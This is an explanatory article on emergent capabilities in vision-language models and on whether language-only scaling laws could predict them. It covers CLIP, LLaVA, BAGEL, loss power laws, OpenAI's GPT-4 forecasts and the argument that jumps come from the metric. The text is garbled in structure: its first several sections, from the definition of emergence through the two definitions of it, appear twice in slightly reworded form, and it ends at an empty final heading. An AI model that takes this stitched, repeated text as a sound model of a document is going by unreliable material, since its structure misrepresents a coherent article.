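# Emergent Capabilities in Vision-Language Models and Their Prediction from Language-Only Scaling

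## What is an emergent capability in a model that handles images and text?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images and text and returns an output, usually text, such as a caption, an answer to a question, or a score for how well a sentence fits a picture. Some VLMs also return images. An emergent capability is one that larger or later models have and smaller or earlier ones lack. The term became common in research on language-only models, which train on text (including computer code), after several went from chance-level performance to success on tasks such as three-digit addition as they grew. Much less research examines whether visual abilities emerge in the same way, or whether they could have been predicted from the results of language-only models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of research on emergence,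 deliberately leaves VLMs out of its systematic treatment.

### Training on text alone

Training starts with cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the preceding tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "money". The model then uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women" and 3% on "students" after "The study found that".

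The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. The loss for that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word was "participants", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.5; if it was "students", about 3.5. The training program then shifts all the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

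Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. The usual scaling law is

$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other letters to models they have already trained, and *E* is the floor that no amount of scale removes. Note that no term in the formula stands for addition, translation or any other particular ability. A forecaster can know the loss of a future model quite precisely and still not know what the model will be able to do.

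### Three ways to add images

Most VLMs contain an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common kind, which cuts the picture into small squares (16 by 16 pixels, say), turns each square into a vector and then runs attention over the vectors. VLM designs differ in what they do with the resulting vectors.

A **contrastive model** matches images with captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step scored every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs against every caption (about a billion scores), then adjusted both encoders to raise the scores of true pairs and lower the rest. The researchers had first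 tried training a model to write out each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order. Switching that baseline to matching images with captions made it another four times more efficient.

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes each candidate class as a caption, and the model picks the caption that best matches the image. This is zero-shot use, meaning that the model has had no training on the task and gets no examples in the prompt. CLIP matched the accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP only outputs a score for how well an image and a caption match, so it cannot write a sentence or draw.

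**An image encoder joined to a language model** is the design behind most VLMs that answer questions. LLaVA is a clear case because its connector is so small. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's image encoder and Vicuna, an openly available chat model, and put a single matrix *W* between them:

$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the same information in the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model receives the picture as if it were extra words. In the first stage of training, the team froze the encoder and the language model and trained only *W*, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second stage, they trained *W* and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images, with the encoder still frozen. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these items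 from captions and object coordinates, with no access to the pictures.

This design makes it easiest to predict vision capabilities from language, because the VLM contains a complete language-only model whose performance is already known, and images enter late and through a narrow channel. However, *Argus-Unified* (2026) points out that models of this type can interpret images but not generate them.

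A **unified model** does both. *Emu3* (2024) describes the purest version. Its developers converted text, images and video into tokens and trained one network from scratch to predict the next token of any kind, so it generates an image token by token, as it does a sentence. Its successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), was trained on more than 10 trillion such tokens and uses 1,024 of them for an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

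Unlike Emu3, ByteDance's unified model BAGEL began as a language model. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5 and copied its parameters to make a second set that handles image generation. The two sets share attention at every layer. One encoder supplies the content of a picture and another supplies its pixel-level detail. BAGEL generates text token by token and generates images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. The term "unified" therefore covers models with and without a language-only ancestor, and language-only scaling is a much stronger basis for forecasting BAGEL's capabilities than Emu3's.

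These designs overlap. LLaVA contains part of CLIP, for example. Bordes, Pang and colleagues sort VLMs into four families by training method in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), but warn that many models mix them. Some developers also drop the separate encoder and feed the picture more or less directly to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that encoder-free models needed about three times the compute to match models with an encoder at all five sizes tested, from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters.

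### What "scale" refers to

Even for language-only models, the word "scale" is a little loose. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, list training compute, number of parameters and training set size as measures of it, and say that no single one captures the rest. Most developers raised compute and parameters together, so it rarely mattered much which of the two they plotted results against.

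Scale in a VLM can mean the size of the language model, the size of the image encoder, or the number of training examples. A developer can change any of these alone, so it matters a great deal which one changed. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP across a nearly hundredfold range of compute and found that performance on new tasks rose smoothly. That trend is for the contrastive model, and it doesn't show what happens when a developer connects a language model ten times larger to the same image encoder. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) varied only the language model, so it provides evidence on that question but not on the effect of a better encoder.

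*NaViL* (2025) reports that the best encoder size, the point past which doubling the encoder barely lowered the loss, rose with the size of the language model, along a straight line on logarithmic axes. A model family that reuses one encoder with every language model therefore scales only one part, and its curve will understate the gains from scaling both together. Developers can also change the number of tokens each image takes up after training. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports measurements on 26 models from two families, with language parts from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Both families gained about equally from a larger language part, but their gains from more image tokens differed sharply, and neither change helped on a substantial fraction of the questions.

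The "8B" in a model's name gives only its parameter count. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) caution that models in the same family may differ in language part, encoder, training data and image processing all at once. They found that the 4B version of Molmo 2, an open VLM, scored 63.5% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, while the 8B version scored 59.3%. This comparison alone doesn't show that a larger language part harms perception.

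### Two definitions of emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Performance typically stays near chance until models reach some threshold size, then rises well above chance. On a test of short arithmetic, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion, about five times as many. Wei and colleagues say that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, since better training data can lower it.

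This definition supports a claim such as "in this family, trained this way, the ability appeared between these two sizes", but not a general one such as "arithmetic takes 13 billion parameters". In VLM families, several parts may change between one size and the next, so the definition also doesn't identify which part is responsible.

Deng and colleagues define emergence **across checkpoints**, the copies of a model that developers save during a single training run. An ability is emergent if early checkpoints lack it and later ones have it. The model's size stays constant while the number of training examples grows. Comparing checkpoints shows the order in which abilities appear and how much training each one took. In BAGEL, the harder kinds of image editing came last, and the loss curves gave no explicit sign of them. But this comparison cannot show whether a smaller model would have gained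 the same abilities with more training, or whether a larger one would have gained them sooner.

I would put less weight on a single run than the clean curves invite.

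## What is an emergent capability in a model that handles images and text?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images and text and usually returns text, such as a caption, an answer to a question, or a score for how well a sentence fits a picture. Some VLMs also return images. An emergent capability is an ability that smaller or earlier models lack and larger or later ones have. The term became common in work on language-only models, which train only on text (including computer code), after several of them went from guessing to succeeding on tasks such as three-digit addition as they grew. There is much less research on whether visual abilities emerge in the same way, or whether they could have been predicted from the results of language-only models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) surveyed the research on emergence in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*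 but chose not to cover VLMs systematically.

### Training on text alone

Training starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the preceding tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "money". From the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 3% to "students" after "The study found that".

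The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the next word was "participants", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.5; if it was "students", the loss is about 3.5. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

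Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. The usual scaling law is

$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other letters to models they have already trained, and *E* is the floor that no amount of scale removes. No term in the formula stands for addition, translation or any other particular ability. A forecaster can know the loss of a future model quite precisely and still not know what the model will be able to do.

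### Three ways to add images

Most VLMs contain an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors. The common kind cuts the picture into small squares (16 by 16 pixels, for example), turns each square into a vector and then runs attention over those vectors (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). VLM designs differ in what they do with the encoder's output.

A contrastive model matches images with captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The team collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step scored every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs against every caption (about a billion scores), then adjusted both encoders to raise the scores of true pairs and lower the rest. The team had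 first trained a model to write out each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that ignored word order. Switching that baseline to matching made it four times more efficient again.

A user can classify a photograph with CLIP by writing each candidate class as a caption and choosing the one that best matches the image. This is called zero-shot use because the model has had no training on the task and gets no examples in the prompt. CLIP equalled the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. It cannot write a sentence or draw, because it only outputs a score for how well an image and a caption match.

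Most VLMs that answer questions join an image encoder to a language model through a small connector. LLaVA is a clear case because its connector is so simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's image encoder and Vicuna, an openly available chat model, and put a single matrix *W* between them:

$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$

$Z_v$ is the encoder's output, and $H_v$ is the same information in the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model receives the picture as if it were a sequence of extra words. The team first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only *W*, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. Then they trained *W* and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images, with the encoder still frozen. A text-only GPT-4 had written these items using only captions and object coordinates.

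This design makes it easiest to predict visual capabilities from language-only scaling, because the VLM contains a complete language-only model with a known performance record, and images enter late and through a narrow channel. However, models of this type can interpret images but not generate them (*Argus-Unified*, 2026).

A unified model can both interpret and generate images. *Emu3* (2024) converts text, images and video into tokens and trains one network from scratch to predict the next token, whatever its type, so the model produces a picture token by token, as it does a sentence. Its successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), was trained on more than 10 trillion such tokens and represents a 512-by-512-pixel image with 1,024 of them.

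Unlike Emu3, ByteDance's unified model BAGEL was built from an existing language model, Qwen2.5. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) copied Qwen2.5's parameters to make a second set that handles image generation. The two sets share attention at every layer. One encoder supplies the content of a picture and another its pixel-level detail. BAGEL generates text token by token and images by turning random noise into a picture. A forecast from text can draw on much more evidence for BAGEL than for Emu3, because only BAGEL has a language-only ancestor, although both models are called "unified".

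These designs overlap. LLaVA contains part of CLIP, and *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which sorts VLMs into four families by training method, notes that many models mix them. Some developers also drop the separate encoder and have the language model process the image directly. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared models with and without an encoder at five sizes, from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. At every size, the encoder-free version needed about three times the compute to match the version with an encoder, so increasing model size alone did not close the gap over that range.

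### What "scale" refers to

The term "scale" is already a little loose for language-only models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) list training compute, number of parameters and training set size as measures of scale, and say that no single one captures the others. Most developers increased compute and parameters together, so it rarely mattered which of the two went on the axis of a plot.

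Scale in a VLM can mean the size of the language model, the size of the image encoder, or the number of training examples. It matters which one is meant, because a developer can change any of them alone. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP across nearly a hundredfold range of compute and found that performance on new tasks rose smoothly. That trend is for a contrastive model, and it doesn't show what happens when someone attaches a language model ten times larger to the same image encoder. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) varied only the size of the language model, so its results bear on that question but not on the effect of a better encoder.

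The parts also interact. In *NaViL* (2025), the best encoder size (roughly, the point past which doubling the encoder barely lowered the loss) rose with the size of the language model, along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Results from a model family that uses the same encoder with every language model therefore probably understate the gains from growing both in proportion. Developers can also change the number of tokens per image, even after training. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) covers 26 models from two families, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The two families gained about equally from a larger language model, but their gains from more image tokens differed sharply. Scaling did not help on a substantial fraction of the questions.

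The "8B" in a model's name is only a parameter count. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Limits of Scale* that models released under one family name may differ in language part, encoder, training data and image processing all at once. They found that the 4B version of Molmo 2, an open VLM, scored 63.5% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, while the 8B version scored 59.3%. That pair alone doesn't show that a larger language part harms perception.

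### Emergence across sizes and across checkpoints

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Performance typically stays near chance up to some threshold in model size, then climbs well above chance. On a test of short arithmetic, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion, about five times as many. Wei and colleagues say the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data can lower it.

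Under this definition, we can say that an ability appeared between two sizes of a particular model family trained in a particular way, but not that the ability always requires a certain number of parameters, such as 13 billion for arithmetic. If several parts of a vision-language model change between sizes, the definition also doesn't identify which one is responsible.

Deng and colleagues define emergence across checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single training run. An ability is emergent if early checkpoints lack it and later ones have it. Model size stays constant while the number of training examples grows. Comparing checkpoints shows the order in which abilities appear and roughly how many training tokens each one takes. In BAGEL, the harder kinds of image editing appeared last, and the loss curves did not explicitly show their emergence. This comparison does not show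 whether a smaller model would have gained the same abilities with more training, or whether a larger one would have gained them sooner.

A clean curve from a single training run is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a set of language-only models, with ten separately trained copies at each size. The same ability could appear at quite different points in different copies, although larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. BAGEL's results are further complicated by changes partway through training, when the team raised the image resolution and increased the share of samples that interleave text with several images or video frames from 25% to 45%. An ability that appears after that point may be partly due to these changes as well as to the extra tokens.

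Researchers still dispute whether such jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring, and some want more evidence than a performance curve. Berti and colleagues consider an ability most convincingly emergent when a compact mechanism inside the network explains it. They say most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against this standard.

### Simplification and emphasis

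Visual simplification means leaving out detail from a picture while keeping it recognisable or keeping its meaning. The walking figure on a pedestrian-crossing sign has no face, fingers or clothes, and drivers grasp it at a glance. *Visual Abstraction* (2019) defines a visual abstraction as meaningful when, for a given point of view and purpose, it preserves the key aspects of the thing and makes the picture much easier to take in. The purpose matters because the same figure would be useless in a passport. People can draw and understand simplified pictures without special training, and *SEVA* (2023) treats a similar understanding of sketches as a milestone for machines.

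Selective emphasis means marking, enlarging or exaggerating parts of an image so that they count more than others, or responding to such marks. An everyday example is a group photograph with one face circled. If someone asks "who is this?", the circle shows which person the question is about, and moving it to another face changes the right answer.

*The Now and Then* (2026), a study of charts, distinguishes two kinds of emphasis, and the distinction also applies here. Extrinsic emphasis is added to a finished picture, as the circle is, while intrinsic emphasis is part of how the picture is drawn, as when a map shows bigger towns as bigger dots. In earlier experiments that the study cites, blur was the most effective cue, followed by size and then colour, and size became less effective as the number of distracting items grew.

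The two abilities overlap, since a sketch that leaves out the background also draws attention to the figure. But the sketch loses information, while a circle drawn on a photograph removes almost none and marks part of the image as important.

For both abilities, understanding such an image is separate from producing one, and a model's design determines which of these it can attempt.

| Model | Understanding a road sign or a circled face | Producing one |
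|---|---|---|
| Language-only | Only from a description in text or code | Only by writing code that draws |
| Contrastive | Scores which caption fits | Cannot |
| Encoder joined to a language model | Answers in words | Only by writing code that draws |
| Unified | Answers in words | Generates or edits the image |

Even in a unified model, skill at understanding images is poor evidence of skill at generating them, and vice versa. Understanding relies on a picture's general meaning and generation on its fine detail, so many developers use a separate encoder for each. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), combining the two in one model has so far transferred little ability from generation to understanding.

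### The forecasting question

Strictly, predicting visual abilities from language-only scaling means saying which will appear, and when, using only the scaling laws and the lists of text abilities with their thresholds, without results from any VLM. The forecaster has to name an ability, say whether it involves understanding or producing images, and give a scale along with the part of the model it applies to. The text record offers little that resembles seeing. One of the closer items in Wei and colleagues' list is a task about directions in a small world laid out as a grid of text, where only the largest GPT-3 model beat chance.

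Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, pose a looser version of the question. They predict a VLM's accuracy *P* with

$P = \hat{A} \cdot S + \hat{B} \cdot \ln D_{mm} + P_0$

where *S* summarises the language model's scores on more than 200 text benchmarks and $D_{mm}$ is the amount of image-text training data. The formula keeps the strength of the language part apart from the number of examples, which is exactly what a forecast needs. However, a forecaster with only the text record would have *S* and none of the constants, because Li and colleagues fitted those to VLMs, out of more than 150 that they trained for the purpose. And *P* is an average over 35 benchmarks, which can rise steadily while one particular skill, such as following a circle drawn on a photograph, stays at chance.

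## What do language-only scaling trends predict, and what do they miss?

Scaling trends for language-only models forecast loss very well, and OpenAI has also used them to forecast scores on a coding test. Predicting particular abilities from loss remains difficult, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the difficulty comes from the models or from how people score them. The answer matters for vision, because if we can't predict a language model's abilities with text from its loss, we have little basis for predicting its abilities with images.

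### The power law for loss

The scaling law in the previous section has separate terms for parameters and data. Forecasters often use a simpler version with one measure of scale at a time:

$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$

*L* is the loss on text held out of training, and *C* is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the training compute. $L_{\infty}$ is the floor that the loss approaches as *C* grows. *A* sets the size of the part of the loss that scale can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. On logarithmic axes, $L - L_{\infty}$ plotted against *C* is a straight line with slope −α. A forecaster trains several small models, fits this line to their losses and extends it to larger values of *C*.

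Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found power laws for all three measures of scale, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as network width or depth made little difference within a wide range. The exponents are small. The exponent for model size was about 0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by 100 cuts it by about 30%.

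The line holds only while model size, data and compute stay in proportion. A large model with too little data is undertrained, and adding parameters helps little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Still, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) points to similar laws for models that generate images and video, so a developer can expect a smooth loss curve for a unified model too.

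### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made in advance, which is rarer than it should be. The team trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted

$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + c$

to their losses, with *c* as the floor. They then predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training set. They made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

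Their other forecast concerned an ability. HumanEval is a test in which the model writes short Python functions, and the score is the share of attempts that work. From models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, the team fitted

$-E_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$

where $E_P$ is an average over a set of problems *P*, and α and *k* are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. The team left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered a prediction for each group before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group.

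OpenAI says it predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance from models that used no more than 1/1,000th of the compute. Those aspects were its loss on code and its pass rate on short coding problems. GPT-4 accepts images, but neither forecast involved any.

The forecast also covers only coding problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. This rule excludes emergent capabilities, since small models score zero on them and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The forecast is therefore good evidence that one can predict how a skill grows when small models already have a little of it, but it is not evidence about skills they lack.

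OpenAI also reports a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a decline. The model has to judge whether a bet was wise based on its odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that appeared abruptly

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had described this mixture of predictable and unpredictable behavior a year before GPT-4. They argued that a large model's loss is predictable and tends to track average performance across many tasks, while any single ability may jump. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but the 13-billion model managed 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters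 scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. Google's program-writing models went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when the parameter count doubled from 68 to 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

A smooth overall loss curve can hide jumps like these. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season's average. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model has gone from failing at the skill to performing it perfectly, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00005, which would be too small to see on a scaling plot.

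Ganguli and colleagues describe a problem that better scaling curves would not solve. A language model accepts any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone prompts the model for it. Researchers fitting a scaling law know which loss to measure, but nobody has a complete list of abilities to plot.

Wei and colleagues collected many more cases of abrupt improvement. The table lists the scales at which some of these abilities first appeared, with training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

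| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
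| Answering truthfully on questions written to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 10,000 in parameters.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the test in the last row, with one example in the prompt, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later did clearly better than chance when it was scaled from 62 to 540 billion parameters without any such change. Performance had stayed flat over several orders of magnitude because the models were too small, not because of a limit in their design.

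Techniques can also be emergent. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which extra training on following instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Researchers who tested the technique only on small models would have had reason to drop it. Others soon got similar gains from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

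These thresholds quickly became outdated. PaLM 62B performed above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B were near chance, possibly in part because of better data. In Wei and colleagues' survey, models first exceeded chance on MMLU at 70 to 280 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, now beats chance comfortably.

### The argument that the jump comes from the metric

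Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Their argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$

The probability of the right token is then $p = e^{-L(N)}$, which also changes smoothly. Now suppose the answer is *n* tokens long and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the accuracy is

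$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n}$

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are as follows.

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |

The model gets two more tokens out of ten right in each of these two steps, but accuracy hardly changes between the first two rows and rises by 32 points between the next two. On a chart of accuracy against model size, this looks like an ability appearing suddenly.

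A small test makes the effect worse. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score exactly zero on a 200-question test about four times in five, so it looks entirely unable to do the task. Having only three or four model sizes on the chart sharpens the corner further. (The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say. They use it because the resulting curves look like the published ones.)

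They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models showed the familiar jump when answers were scored by exact match. But the same outputs improved smoothly with scale under token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to change to correct the answer. When the team generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

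They also went through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that counts only the top-ranked option. Multiple comparisons are a further worry. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a few combinations will show a jump by luck. (The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million. The product is 88,000, which is still plenty.)

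The vision experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues are the most relevant here. They chose images because, as far as they knew, nobody had observed abrupt changes in the abilities of vision networks. If changing only the metric produced one, that would show the metric was enough to cause it.

In one experiment, researchers trained small autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on small colour photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers measured the share of test images with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly for some cutoffs. In another experiment, they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but the curve had a sharp corner when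 a model had to get every character in a sequence right. A classic digit-recognition network behaved the same way on sets of digits.

These networks are tiny and none of them handles language, so the results can't show that any particular jump in a VLM comes from the scoring method. They do show that a jump on a chart is weak evidence of a change inside a vision network until someone has checked a finer-grained score. This applies, for instance, to any visual test that gives credit only when the model names every object in a scene. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that large models may have genuine emergent abilities, and that they know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds. Such thresholds could matter a lot for simplified drawings, which a viewer may either recognise or not.

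### Replies to the metric argument

One reply is that people need the whole answer to be right. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that outputs 2724 is one token away under edit distance, but its answer is off by 7,000, which would be a serious error in accounting. They also note that some of the smoothness in Schaeffer and colleagues' charts comes from switching to a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

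This is right about what matters to users, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could have forecast the jump. A forecaster who knows *p* for a future model can easily calculate its tenth power, but small errors in *p* grow. A forecast of 0.93 when the true value is 0.97 gives 48% instead of 74%. The forecaster also needs *p* for the task in question, while the scaling law gives an average over all text.

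All-or-nothing scoring of long answers does not fully explain sudden jumps in ability, because Wei and colleagues pointed out that abilities also jump on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability the model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still choose a wrong one.

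For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. On BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* why this smooth improvement may mislead. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and a model that is confidently wrong gets a higher score, which is worse. The confidently wrong model can therefore improve its score a lot by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the subject. In their data, the score fell smoothly at first but did not drop below 0.75 until accuracy also began to rise.

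### Abilities below a loss threshold

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language-only models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 tests against loss instead of model size. Their main result was that models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed as well as a large one trained for less time if the two had the same loss.

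On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and a set of maths word problems in English and in Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option, which is a continuous measure, also began to improve at that loss.

This leads to their definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold, and loss follows a power law in the number of parameters *N* with the amount of data fixed, then the ability appears at

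$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_{\infty})^{-1/\alpha}$

where $N_0$ is a fitted constant. This is the closest thing in the language-only record to a bridge between the scaling law and a particular ability. It's a fragile bridge, though. Since α is small, 1/α is large. With an exponent of 0.076 it is about 13, so a 10% error in the gap between threshold and floor changes the predicted size by a factor of about 3.5.

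The bigger problem is that Du and colleagues found the loss threshold η = 2.2 by training models past it. They warn that this value depends on the tokens and the training text, so it can't carry over to another developer's models, and that further thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales. Different abilities can also have different thresholds. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models had to recall and continue sequences from earlier in the input. Models of different sizes mostly gained a given ability at about the same loss, but loss had to fall to about 0.065 before they could predict the first item of a recalled sequence, and only to a little over 0.1 before they could predict the second. Loss can also fail to predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite 2025 work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity (a measure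 computed from loss) but very different abilities when the distribution of the data shifted.

In a VLM like LLaVA, the language model reaches its text loss before training on images begins. We might use a text-loss threshold to judge whether the language model is good enough for a task that mixes reading and reasoning, but we can't use it to judge whether the connector passes on the visual information.

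Wei and colleagues found that loss on six tasks with abrupt accuracy curves improved even at model sizes where accuracy was flat, but concluded that this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would take off. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after the large models existed, and Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought their work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A smooth measure found afterwards helps later forecasters choose what to plot, but unlike OpenAI's coding forecast, it was not a prediction that could have turned out wrong. A later section covers methods that try to predict emergence in advance.

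### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

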